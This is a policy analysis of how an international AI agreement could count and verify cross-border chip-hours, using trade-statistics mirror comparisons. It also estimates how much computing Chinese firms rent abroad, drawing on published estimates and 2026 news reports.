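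Hidden chips are harder to deal with because they are missing from both sides of the identity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although it did not try to include smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. For now, the identity is much more useful for registered clusters than for the whole world.

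### What the remedies cost

An agreement could require all members to use one rule, have them report under two rules but make only one binding, or count hours toward the host's total unless the renting state accepts them. Any of the three would give the correct total of 200,000 for A and B.

| Remedy | A's count | B's count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location rule for all | 100,000 | 100,000 | B uses up allowance on A's firms |
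| Use rule for all | 130,000 | 70,000 | A needs a higher limit; providers must identify customers |
| Both reported, use binding | 130,000 | 70,000 | As above, plus a second set of figures |
| Host pays by default, A accepts nothing | 100,000 | 100,000 | B uses up allowance on A's firms |
| Host pays by default, A accepts everything | 130,000 | 70,000 | A needs a higher limit |

A single mandatory rule is the simplest option, but one side loses. If each state had a limit of 100,000 chips and both had to count chips by the state that uses them, A would be 30,000 over its limit, while B could add 30,000 chips for its own firms. Negotiators could compensate A with a higher starting limit. They would also need common tests for owners, parent companies and resellers, as the Supreme Court's reasoning about taxes suggests.

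Dual reporting would show how the two counting rules differ. A would file 100,000 by location and 130,000 by use, and B would file 100,000 and 70,000. Each column adds up to 200,000, so officials would notice if someone had mixed them. States could no longer gain by choosing a favourable rule, though they could still argue over which column should be binding. Providers would do most of the extra work, and A would have to reveal how much its firms depend on foreign chips. The by-use column would also let states compare hosts' and renters' figures.

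The default charge has a precedent in the "throwback" rules that some American states use to tax "nowhere income", which no state would otherwise tax. The tax research group ITEP (2011) describes how these rules can make all of a company's profits taxable. When a company ships goods from Oregon to a state that cannot tax the company, Oregon counts those sales as its own. Twenty-two states had a throwback rule for goods in 2023. The United Nations' *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961) also uses territory as the fallback, requiring a member state to grant nationality to a person born on its territory who would otherwise be stateless.

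Oregon's rule has an exception that a computing agreement should not copy. If the destination state could tax the income but chooses not to, Oregon leaves the sales out of its own share. A similar exception for chips would let A avoid the charge by declining it. The agreement should instead charge the host whenever no member accepts the hours, even if a member could have. Each hour would then count once. If A accepted the hours on 20,000 of its 30,000 rented chips, A's count would be 120,000 and B's 80,000.

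A state under a limit would rather not have any hours counted against it, so B would have to refuse rentals that A had not agreed to count. A's firms would then need their government's approval to rent in B, and B's cloud companies would lose some sales. A host with spare allowance could skip this requirement and perhaps charge more for its chips. The host is probably the right state to screen rentals because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a provider or host government can reasonably be expected to detect violations on its own machines or territory sooner than an international inspector.

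Small host countries would face the greatest risk. Suppose a country's own firms use 5,000 chips while foreign firms rent another 100,000 there. If the renting states accepted none of the rented chips, the host's count would be 105,000, or 21 times its own use. Throwback taxes have the same problem. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of these taxes, calls them "the wrong tax, at the wrong rate, in the wrong state". The Multistate Tax Commission's *Notes on Throwbacks* (2023) warns that they can be very large compared with the profit a state would otherwise tax, and that they give firms a reason to locate in states without the rule.

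Cloud companies could move their data centres to countries outside the agreement. Members would need to restrict chip exports to those countries, or at least count the computing their own firms rented there. To protect small hosts, the agreement could require renting states to accept or refuse to have the hours counted as theirs before a large contract begins, so that the host could turn the customer away if the state refused.

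The best arrangement is probably a binding rule that counts computing hours against the state that uses them, with figures by location reported alongside. Hours should count against the host state only as a last resort. For resold chips, that means only if the state of the last identifiable company is outside the agreement or refuses the hours. Host states would still take on some risk, but they could limit it by checking who would accept the hours before allowing the rental.

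## Matching what hosts and renters declare

Even with a single counting rule, an agreement needs a way to check the figures that states report. The balancing identity doesn't reveal when a host has entered one renter's hours under another's name. Trade statisticians can catch this kind of error by comparing one country's reported exports to another with the second country's reported imports from the first, which should be equal. They call these paired figures mirror statistics. For computing, each host state would declare the chip-hours it supplied to each renting state, and each renting state would declare the chip-hours its firms used in each host state. No agreement includes such a comparison yet, but trade data give a good idea of how much two records can differ even when both countries report honestly.

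### Two records of the same hours

Suppose host state B declares that it supplied 50 million chip-hours to firms from A last year, while A declares that its firms used 38 million in B. The absolute asymmetry is the difference between the two figures, 12 million. The relative asymmetry divides this difference by their mean:

Relative asymmetry = (50 − 38) ÷ 44 = 27%

Garber, Peck and Howell (2018) use this formula for American trade in *Understanding Asymmetries Between BEA's and Partner Countries' Trade Statistics*. The formula gives zero when the figures agree and 200% when only one side reports anything. In *A novel Asymmetry Resolution Mechanism for solving asymmetries in International Trade*, Papaspyrou and Papadopoulos of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, instead divide by the sum of the two figures, which would give 14% for the same hours. An agreement that sets a tolerance therefore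 has to specify the formula.

The comparison has one cell for each pairing of a host with a renting state. The table adds two more cells to the example, with figures in millions of chip-hours.

| Host | Renting state | Host declares | Renter declares | Difference | Relative asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 50 | 38 | +12 | +27% |
| B | C | 20 | 32 | −12 | −46% |
| D | A | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
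| Total | | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0% |

The totals agree, although two of the three cells are wrong. This could happen if a firm from A rents chips in B through a subsidiary in C. B's provider traced the parent company and entered 12 million chip-hours under A, while C counted the subsidiary as its own. Under the parent test, B's entry is correct. An auditor who added up the absolute differences would get 24 million and know to look further.

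American trade data contain a similar pattern. In 2015 the United States recorded $228.4 billion of services exports to the EU, and EU countries recorded $227.9 billion of imports from the United States. But the American figure for exports to the UK, then an EU member, was $28.2 billion higher than the British figure, while the American figure for the Netherlands was $15.4 billion lower than the Dutch one. Garber and colleagues suspect that the United States recorded some sales to other EU countries as sales to the UK. For example, an American exporter might name the UK as its customer's country when the buyer was the German affiliate of a British company. Trade statistics should count that sale under Germany, but a use account based on the parent test would count it under the UK.

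### The gaps in services trade

Services often leave no border record comparable to the customs record for goods. The OECD's *Monitoring global services trade* (2025) attributes severe data gaps and large asymmetries between trading partners' figures to the intangible nature of services. The best-studied case is trade between the United States and the UK. For 2015, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) put US services exports to the UK at $67.6 billion, while the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put them at $39.3 billion. For UK services exports to the US, the ONS reported $77.4 billion and the BEA $53.6 billion. Each country therefore had a surplus with the other by its own figures, and the two gaps totalled $52.0 billion.

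The two offices began a joint search for the causes in July 2017. Some were differences in definition, such as the ONS counting the margin that banks earn on loans and deposits as trade in services while the BEA recorded it elsewhere. The differences in definition that the offices could quantify explained 30–35% of the gap in British exports to the United States. Applying the same definitions to both countries' figures would have widened the gap in American exports by about 5%. Garber and colleagues report that an earlier comparison with Canada also traced only a small part of the difference to definitions, and most of it to the two countries' different source data. The American and British offices could not simply compare what individual firms had told them, because confidentiality laws limit the exchange of such data.

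Years of joint work have not closed the gap. ONS (2018) put the total asymmetry with the United States at £32.8 billion for 2016. A later ONS article describes further meetings with the BEA and with several European statistical offices and central banks, but ONS figures published in August 2026 put the total at £76.2 billion for 2024. Much of the increase reflects growth in trade, since the gap was about 40% of the UK's recorded services trade with the United States in 2016 and 38% in 2024. Across 50 partner countries, the gaps totalled £303.0 billion, or 47.4% of the UK's services trade with them.

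Common definitions help in some cases. When the ONS compares only the types of service that it and Switzerland both report, the gap in British imports from Switzerland falls from £10.4 billion to almost nothing. The same adjustment leaves the gap in exports to the United States at about £62 billion. The ONS classifies that whole gap as definitional, partly because American figures for the UK include Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. The islands can't be the main explanation, because including them raises the American figure for imports, which is still far below the British figure for exports.

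Reported exports of services also tend to exceed reported imports because exporters are easier to survey. Garber and colleagues note that exporters tend to be large firms in a few industries, while importers may be small firms or individuals scattered across the economy. Worldwide, the excess grew from about 2% in 2005 to over 5% in 2018–2019, according to Liberatore and Wettstein (2021), in *The OECD-WTO Balanced Trade in Services Database (BaTIS)*. Their figures imply an excess of about 60% in telecommunications, computer and information services, the category that includes cloud computing. AI chips likewise have a few large providers and many customers, so hosts would probably report higher figures than renters even if everyone were honest.

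### Why an average is a poor remedy

The balanced database, which the OECD maintains with the World Trade Organization (WTO), replaces each pair of conflicting figures with a weighted average. The weights depend on how well each country's figures usually match those of its partners. If B scored 0.8 and A scored 0.7, the balanced figure for A's use in B would be:

(0.8 × 50 + 0.7 × 38) ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 44.4 million chip-hours

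The method also gives less weight to estimates than to reported data. It fills in missing flows, which matters because only about 65 economies report even part of their services trade by partner. A newer edition of *The OECD-WTO Balanced Trade in Services Database (BaTIS)* covers 202 economies from 2005 to 2023 and 26 categories of service.

Averaging suits economists who need a single complete table, but it would work badly under a limit. If A's firms had actually used 50 million chip-hours, A could reduce its entry by 5.6 million by leaving out 12 million. A would keep nearly half the benefit of its false declaration even after the auditor had found the discrepancy. The true figure can also lie outside the range of the two reports, as Garber and colleagues point out. Liberatore and Wettstein prefer that countries find the causes of their asymmetries instead of relying on mechanical balancing.

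### The IMF's cloud cases

Two countries can also disagree because the billing company is in a different country from the data centre. In an example from the draft cloud guidance that IMF staff prepared for the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, a user pays 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in a second country. The headquarters passes 60 to a subsidiary in a third country, which runs the data centre that does the work.

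| Recording | User's country | Data centre's country | Headquarters' country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Imports 100 from the data centre's country | Exports 100 to the user's country and pays 40 in dividends | Receives 40 in dividends |
| Practical | Imports 100 from the headquarters' country | Exports 60 to the headquarters' country | Exports 100 and imports 60 |

The preferred version shows where the service came from, but statisticians have to construct payments that nobody made. The user never paid the data centre's country, and the subsidiary never formally paid the dividend. The draft instead recommends the practical version, which follows the actual payments. Cloud companies often move work between data centres, and even they can't easily determine where a particular job ran. If only one of two partner countries constructed the missing payments, this would create a new asymmetry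 in their data and affect their GDP differently.

The practical method can also inflate the trade statistics. Some cloud companies bill through centres in Luxembourg, although their headquarters and the related intellectual property are elsewhere. In the example, a billing centre in a fourth country would add another sale of 100. Total recorded services exports are 100 under the preferred method, 160 under the practical method, and 260 under the practical method with a billing centre.

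Counting chip-hours avoids part of this problem. A payment of 100 can be divided into costs of 60 and profit of 40, but all the chip-hours it buys are run in the data centre and none in the billing centre. A large cluster is also easier to locate than an ordinary cloud service, because a firm that reserves 15,000 connected chips for a year needs them in one place, and the contract can specify the building.

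Honest states could still record the same rental differently. If an American company owns the chips in B, a firm from A may tell its government that it bought 50 million chip-hours from the United States. Neither A's entry for the United States nor B's entry for A would then have a match, so one properly declared rental would produce two asymmetries of 200%. The agreement should therefore count the state where the chips are located as the supplier and require providers to print that location on their invoices.

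### Asking companies about the cloud

The quality of the tables also depends on what companies can tell their governments. In Eurostat's September 2025 survey, the countries that could collect any data on cross-border cloud services generally did so by surveying businesses. Many used tax registrations to assign payments to countries, or left that to the companies. EU data protection law allows companies to find out where their data are stored, but industry told Eurostat that companies often struggle to identify the country that provides the service. The Working Group's draft suggests that countries may need to exchange data.

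The United States has had trouble collecting data even from the companies that sell cloud services. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) added questions on cloud revenue, costs and staff to its 2019 and 2024 surveys of American multinationals. Few companies answered the questions, despite the BEA's efforts to reach them. Some that did answer were cloud customers rather than providers. They had moved their own computer systems to the cloud and reported the revenue they thought the move had supported.

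A renting state could easily get similar answers about AI chips if it asked its companies how much foreign computing they used. A bank, for example, might include the chips behind an API it subscribes to, which the agreement already counts toward the API developer's state. It would be safer to ask only companies with large rental contracts, and to ask for figures that appear on their invoices. The Working Group's draft includes a sample questionnaire that asks companies whether they know where their provider's data centres are. A computing return should also allow "unknown" as an answer, since a guess would create a false match or a false discrepancy.

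### A comparison designed for chip-hours

No draft agreement contains a full procedure for matching computing declarations, so the rules below are hypothetical. They aim first to remove causes of mismatched declarations that don't involve concealment. The table lists five such causes that could lead B to declare 50 million chip-hours and A about 38 million.

| Cause | How it could produce the gap | Rule that would prevent it |
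|---|---|---|
| Unit | A's firms reserved 50 million chip-hours and ran jobs for 76% of them | Both sides declare reserved hours |
| Chip type | A entered 9.2 million hours on B200 chips without converting them; B converted them to 21.2 million | Both sides use one conversion table |
| Date | A cluster of 15,000 H100s started on 1 December, and A left out December because the bill came in January | Both sides go by when the chips were available |
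| Location | A entered 12 million under the provider's home state | The invoice names the data centre |
| Parent | A subsidiary in C used 12 million, and A didn't know about it | The contract record names the parent company |

A common contract number would make most of these errors easy to find. The provider would assign a long random number to each large contract when the parties sign it, and print that number on every invoice with the location, type of chip and hours. The customer would report the same number to its own government. If the customer sublet some of the chips, the new contract would cite the original number, so an auditor could subtract the sublet hours from the customer's total. Instead of knowing only that A's total for B is 12 million too low, the auditor might find that 40 contracts match and one is missing.

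Small customers don't justify this much paperwork. For them, the renting state could accept the host's figure, which comes from the provider's records. Similarly, the United States and Canada each replace some of their own trade figures with the other's when the other country clearly has better data. But a copied figure provides no independent check, so auditors would have to examine how the provider assigns small customers to states.

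The tolerance should depend on the size of a dangerous omission. In a cell of 2 billion chip-hours, a 5% margin would allow a difference of 100 million, more than the roughly 70 million that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. An agreement could require an investigation of any difference above 2% or 5 million chip-hours, whichever is smaller. It would also need to limit each renting state's combined difference across hosts, because a state could otherwise hide a whole run by leaving out 5 million chip-hours in each of 14 hosts. The sign of the difference over time is also useful, because random errors should not consistently favour one side. A gap that always favours the renter probably has a systematic cause, though not necessarily a dishonest one. Papaspyrou and Papadopoulos note that asymmetries in services trade tend to keep the same size and sign for years.

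### Comparing contracts in confidence

Trade statisticians often can't compare individual firms' records, and AI companies would object even more strongly to showing foreign governments their contracts. But an auditor could find the contracts that don't match without reading the ones that do:

1. Each state puts a contract's number and the reporting period through a public formula called a hash, which turns them into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse.
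2. It makes a second code from the same information plus the chip-hours, rounded to the nearest thousand.
3. The auditor compares the codes from both states. If both codes match, the declarations agree. If only the first matches, the states disagree about the hours. If neither matches, one side has left the contract out or recorded a different number.

The states would then show the auditor only the contracts in question. Occasionally, two nearly identical figures would round to different values and cause a false alarm. The method can be simpler than the private set intersection that Heim and Egan recommend for matching customers, because an outsider can't guess a long random number. But company registration numbers come from public lists, so anyone could run the whole list through the formula and see which codes appeared.

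The auditor would still need each state's total for every partner state. If only one contract linked two states, that total would reveal the contract's size. National laws would also have to permit the exchange of this data. Members could make consent to the exchange a standard condition of large rental contracts.

### Settling a disagreement

Eurostat's Asymmetry Resolution Mechanism, launched in 2022, is a useful model for handling disputes. It ranks gaps between what EU countries report by their absolute size, their relative size and the amount of trade involved. For each selected case, Eurostat prepares a briefing note, gives the two countries a secure way to exchange information, and meets with both. It closes a case only when a known correction has significantly shrunk the gap, because errors can cancel out by chance and a gap that disappears by itself may come back.

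Papaspyrou and Papadopoulos describe the results after two years. Eurostat started with 24 cases worth €54 billion, about 22% of all services gaps between EU countries. By March 2024 it had resolved three. Revisions to the data for 2020 reduced the gaps in the selected cases by 13%, compared with 4% in all other cases. The larger reduction is encouraging, but Eurostat had picked large gaps, which would tend to shrink somewhat in any revision. Papaspyrou and Papadopoulos expected Eurostat to resolve more cases after countries revised their data in September 2024.

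A computing agreement couldn't wait two years, since a firm can train a large model in a few months. It would need deadlines and a temporary entry for the disputed hours. In the example, A accepts 38 million chip-hours, and the other 12 million could provisionally count against B under the fallback rule for hours that no renting state accepts. B could move them to A's account by producing the contract, the allocation logs and evidence of the customer's parent company. A would have little to gain from denying a rental that B could document. But if the customer had hidden its parent well, the hours would keep counting against B.

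If instead A declared 50 million and B only 38 million, the agreement should count all 50 million toward A, since a state under a limit rarely has a reason to overstate its own use. Inspectors should look at B's idle hours, because the missing 12 million must have run on chips that B listed as idle, assigned to someone else or left out of the register.

### When both declarations are wrong

Suppose A's firms really used 50 million chip-hours in B. The table shows what the comparison would detect.

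| What the states do | B declares | A declares | Relative asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything | 50 million | 50 million | 0% |
| A leaves the hours out | 50 million | 0 | 200% |
| B leaves the hours out | 0 | 50 million | 200% |
| Both understate the hours | 38 million | 38 million | 0% |
| Both leave the hours out | 0 | 0 | No entries to compare |

The method works best when only one side omits transactions. In trade data, for example, Liberatore and Wettstein's balanced figure for Bermuda's services exports is more than 40 times what Bermuda reports. The United States, Ireland and other partners record large transactions with Bermuda, mostly in insurance and finance, that do not appear in its own statistics. A renting state that declared nothing would stand out in the same way, as long as its hosts reported honestly.

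But a renter needs only one cooperative host. B earns money from the rental, and if it lists the chips as idle, neither state has to count the hours. The two tables then agree, and the balancing identity still holds. Power readings or payments could expose the arrangement. At $2 per chip-hour, 50 million hours cost $100 million, while the declared 38 million would cost $76 million.

Contract numbers and shared invoices also make the two tables less independent. If both states copy their figures from the same provider's invoices, a mistake on an invoice appears in both tables, and they still match. American and British trade statistics have the opposite problem, because the two offices use separate sources that they can't easily reconcile. An auditor could restore some independence by comparing a sample of computing invoices with the customer's own records of when its jobs ran.

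The World Bank's *Compute* estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports. If the provider's home state reported the supplier's side of each rental, the US government would supply half the evidence for most rentals, and an error in its method would affect almost every renting state. If host states reported instead, more governments would share the work, although many of them would depend on the same American companies for their data.

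Most computing may have only one declaration. When a firm rents chips in its own country, the host and renting state are the same, so there is nothing to compare. In the earlier example of two states with 100,000 chips each, firms rented only 30,000 of the 200,000 chips across a border. The mirror comparison would cover 15% of the computing, and the other 85% would depend on the chip register, providers' records and inspections. Rentals to firms from outside the agreement would also depend on these sources, because only the host declares them.

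## How much computing Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese firms' rental of AI chips abroad is the best-studied case of cross-border computing, but only the cloud companies have the customer records needed to measure it. Researchers estimate it from chip sales, press reports of deals, and guesses about how much computing Chinese AI services need. Their estimates for 2026 range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The low figure is the total of known deals, and the high figure is the amount on the market. The true amount is probably much closer to the low figure.

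### Upper and lower bounds

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates an upper bound by starting with all the advanced chips sold since 2022 and subtracting those that Chinese firms can't be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
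| Remove chips that American frontier labs use | 11 million |
| Sort through the smaller and unidentified buyers | 9 million |

King subtracts about 5 million for the labs, well above the 2.9 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025. The figure is higher partly because King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, since new chips take three to six months to install and test. The last step concerns buyers labelled "Other" in Epoch AI's sales data. According to Epoch AI, the most important of these are probably neoclouds, smaller and newer cloud companies that focus on AI.

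Chinese firms could rent 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any of them. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them all would cost $158 billion a year, about ten times what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. King doesn't think this upper bound is likely either.

The lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the actual amount is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. Any unreported deals would make the actual amount higher, but the figure could also be too high, because press reports often describe clusters that aren't running yet.

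### Counting the supply

ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the computing available to Chinese firms, one based on supply and the other on demand. The supply estimate adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data and company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Press reports and a simulation |
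| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports; Huawei made about 700,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Press reports, tender documents and a simulation |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The simulation for remote access picks a random size for each known project from a range of possible sizes, adds them up, and repeats this many times. The largest uncertainty comes from Oracle's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which ByteDance uses. The simulation also applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. Including one is reasonable, since some rentals are surely unreported, but its value is a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

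The smuggling estimate is just as fragile. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Super Micro indictment came out.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million is more appropriate. The total also doesn't account for chips that have burned out.

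### Counting the demand

The demand-side article in ChinaTalk ignores the chips and estimates how much work they do:

1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time at ChinaTalk's 55% rate, China needs about 431,000.
2. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
3. If only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use, because the rest is in transit, being set up or held in reserve, the fleet is about 2.8 million.

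This nearly matches the supply-side total, and the two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the result depends heavily on the 20% figure, which comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The third step may also count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips that are busy at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle overnight and training clusters that are idle between runs. On average, about 271,000 chips are busy, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives a fleet of only 1.4 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

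In principle, the gap between demand and domestic supply could show how much computing Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's figures put 1.8 million H100e inside China, so a demand of 2.8 million would leave 1 million to come from abroad. But the gap could range from 0.1 million to 3.8 million with the lower and higher demand figures, and there would be no gap with a fleet of 1.4 million. Even a well-measured gap could come from undetected smuggling instead of rental. The 20% also fits rented chips poorly, since cloud customers don't normally rent chips that are still in transit.

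It is also unclear what firms use the rented chips for. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* (2026) reports that many firms have compromised by training abroad and running inference at home. ChinaTalk's supply-side article says that delays over long distances probably rule out large-scale training, but this seems mistaken, because most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre. However, ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese training, 128,000 H100e, is only an eighth of its estimate for remote access, so either firms also run a lot of inference abroad or one of the figures is far off.

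### China's total under each rule

The supply-side figures make it easiest to compare the three counting rules, because they come from one set of estimates and separate chips in China from those abroad. The table assumes that Chinese companies own and use all the chips in China.

| Rule | What counts toward China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips | 1.8 million |
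| Ownership | The same, plus chips that Chinese companies own abroad | At least 1.8 million |
| Use | The same as for location, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million |

The use rule gives China a total 56% higher than the location rule does. If all the chips were available all year, that total would be about 25 billion chip-hours, including 9 billion from abroad. The 25 billion figure is probably too high, because some of the chips were not yet installed.

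The ownership total has no upper figure because ChinaTalk doesn't separate chips that Chinese companies rent abroad from those they own there. Ownership can also be hard to judge. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company it rented chips from, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

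Megaspeed's case also shows that it can be hard to tell smuggling from rental. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. If those chips were in China, they would count toward China under the location rule. If Chinese firms were renting them in Malaysia, only the use rule would count them as Chinese. The use total would be the same either way, as long as researchers didn't count the chips as both smuggled and rented. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

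Even the location total could be quite inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that median instead of ChinaTalk's estimate would raise the location total to 2 million and the use total to just over 3 million.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a still higher figure in *No Red Flags* of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. That would be about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all GB200s, based on Epoch AI's power figures. The estimate may be higher partly because it is for a later date. Part of the evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records sending to China. According to the paper, China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records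 where it ships them, so the gap includes servers that reached China through other countries. The gap also includes ordinary servers without AI chips.

Official Chinese figures could provide a check. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is based on 16-bit speeds, which is close to ChinaTalk's location total, but only 0.8 million if it is based on 8-bit speeds.

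### Why rental adds 60% or 80%

King writes that rental could be increasing China's computing by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100e would mean an increase of at least 80%. The percentages differ mostly because they are based on different amounts of rental. The 60% presumably goes with King's own figure of 670,000 H100e, which fits if China's other computing comes to about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes that amount to Chinese owners, excluding smuggled chips.

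The result also depends on what counts as China's own computing.

| China's own computing | With 670,000 H100e rented | With 1,026,000 H100e rented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (Epoch AI, without smuggled chips) | 61% | 93% |
| 1.4 million (ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips) | 49% | 75% |
| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk, all chips in China) | 37% | 56% |

ChinaTalk's totals therefore imply an increase of 56%, well below the 80%. The last row is the right one for comparing the location and use rules, because smuggled chips are physically in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's computing, while ChinaTalk's figures give 52%.

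### Rented, available, contracted and planned

Many of the large numbers reported for South-East Asia measure contracted power or investment, not computing rented by Chinese firms. Data centres in Johor had contracts for less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and now have contracts for more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to research by the consultancy Structure Research cited in *Caijing*. If all of that power went to AI chips, it could run about 2.8 million H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. But contracts can cover data centres that haven't been built yet, and not all of the customers are Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, though it expects much of the region's new computing to serve Chinese customers.

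Installed chips are better evidence, but they don't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100e in October 2026, up from 282,000 in April. Epoch AI bases this estimate on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and company statements, and lists the chips' owner as unknown. The campus would account for most of King's lower bound if Chinese firms rented all of it, but the location rule would count all of it toward Malaysia whoever rented it.

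Planned clusters can be far larger than the hardware already running. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance, equal to about 90,000 H100e. The cloud company that would own it was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time. Until the chips were running, a count that included the whole cluster would have overstated ByteDance's use.

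Signed deals can also fall through. In November 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the US Commerce Department's rule on remote access came out, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip of Tencent's deal in Japan, $150 million would have covered about 4,300 H100e. Nanos and colleagues write that server makers have reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they can't ship existing orders, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Estimates from the spring of 2026 may therefore be too high for 2027, particularly if they include planned clusters.

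A use account would avoid most of these problems, because it would count only chip-hours that a provider had already made available.

### What governments tried to find out in 2026

The US government became much more interested in remote access after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The model scored close to the best American ones. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling an Anthropic model. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

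Any servers Moonshot acquired would count toward China in an account based on ownership, wherever they were, but any chips it rented in Thailand would count toward China only in an account based on use. The quoted statement doesn't include the number of chips or any dates, so chip-hours can't be calculated for either.

China's foreign ministry responded the next day. According to *Caijing*, its spokesman Lin Jian attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance and its commitment to international cooperation, and objected to politicizing trade and technology. In his reply, Lin neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

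A few days after Kratsios's post, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing how Chinese firms reach Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that officials were making one list of countries whose black markets send chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote access was generally legal. *Caijing* notes exceptions, such as when a firm hides its real owner from the provider or is already on a US blacklist. The foreign ministry had not responded to the review when *Caijing*'s article came out in August.

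The review was a good opportunity to measure rental, but it doesn't seem to have produced a public estimate. BIS gave no figure for the computing involved when it announced its rule on remote access in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Later reports about Moonshot don't settle the claim about Thailand. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that the company was looking for remote access to chips in Europe. This was before the new rule, and Hess described an inquiry rather than a rental, so the report adds nothing to China's count.

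Four days later, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a deal for 32 servers with banned chips. Grunewald adds that Chinese financing filings list a drone distributor as the servers' owner and an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary as its supplier. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate and each server has the usual eight chips, the deal covers about 600 H100e. Because the servers are in China, they count toward China under all three rules and aren't part of its foreign rental. The documents might support the general claim that Moonshot had access to banned hardware, but they concern a different chip in a different country.

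### The records that would help most

The most useful missing record is a list of the largest offshore clusters, with the chip-hours each provider made available to firms with a Chinese parent. A few entries might narrow the range of estimates considerably. The largest joint cluster of ByteDance and Oracle is forecast at around 600,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all remote access and about 90% of King's lower bound. Oracle's allocation logs would show how much of it is running and whether ByteDance has all of it.

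Records are also missing for the neoclouds. ChinaTalk considers Chinese access to them the least understood part of the subject, and its multiplier for undiscovered rentals partly makes up for the missing records. If each neocloud reported how much computing it rents to Chinese customers in total, those figures would replace much of that guess. Large American providers could report the same total without naming their customers.

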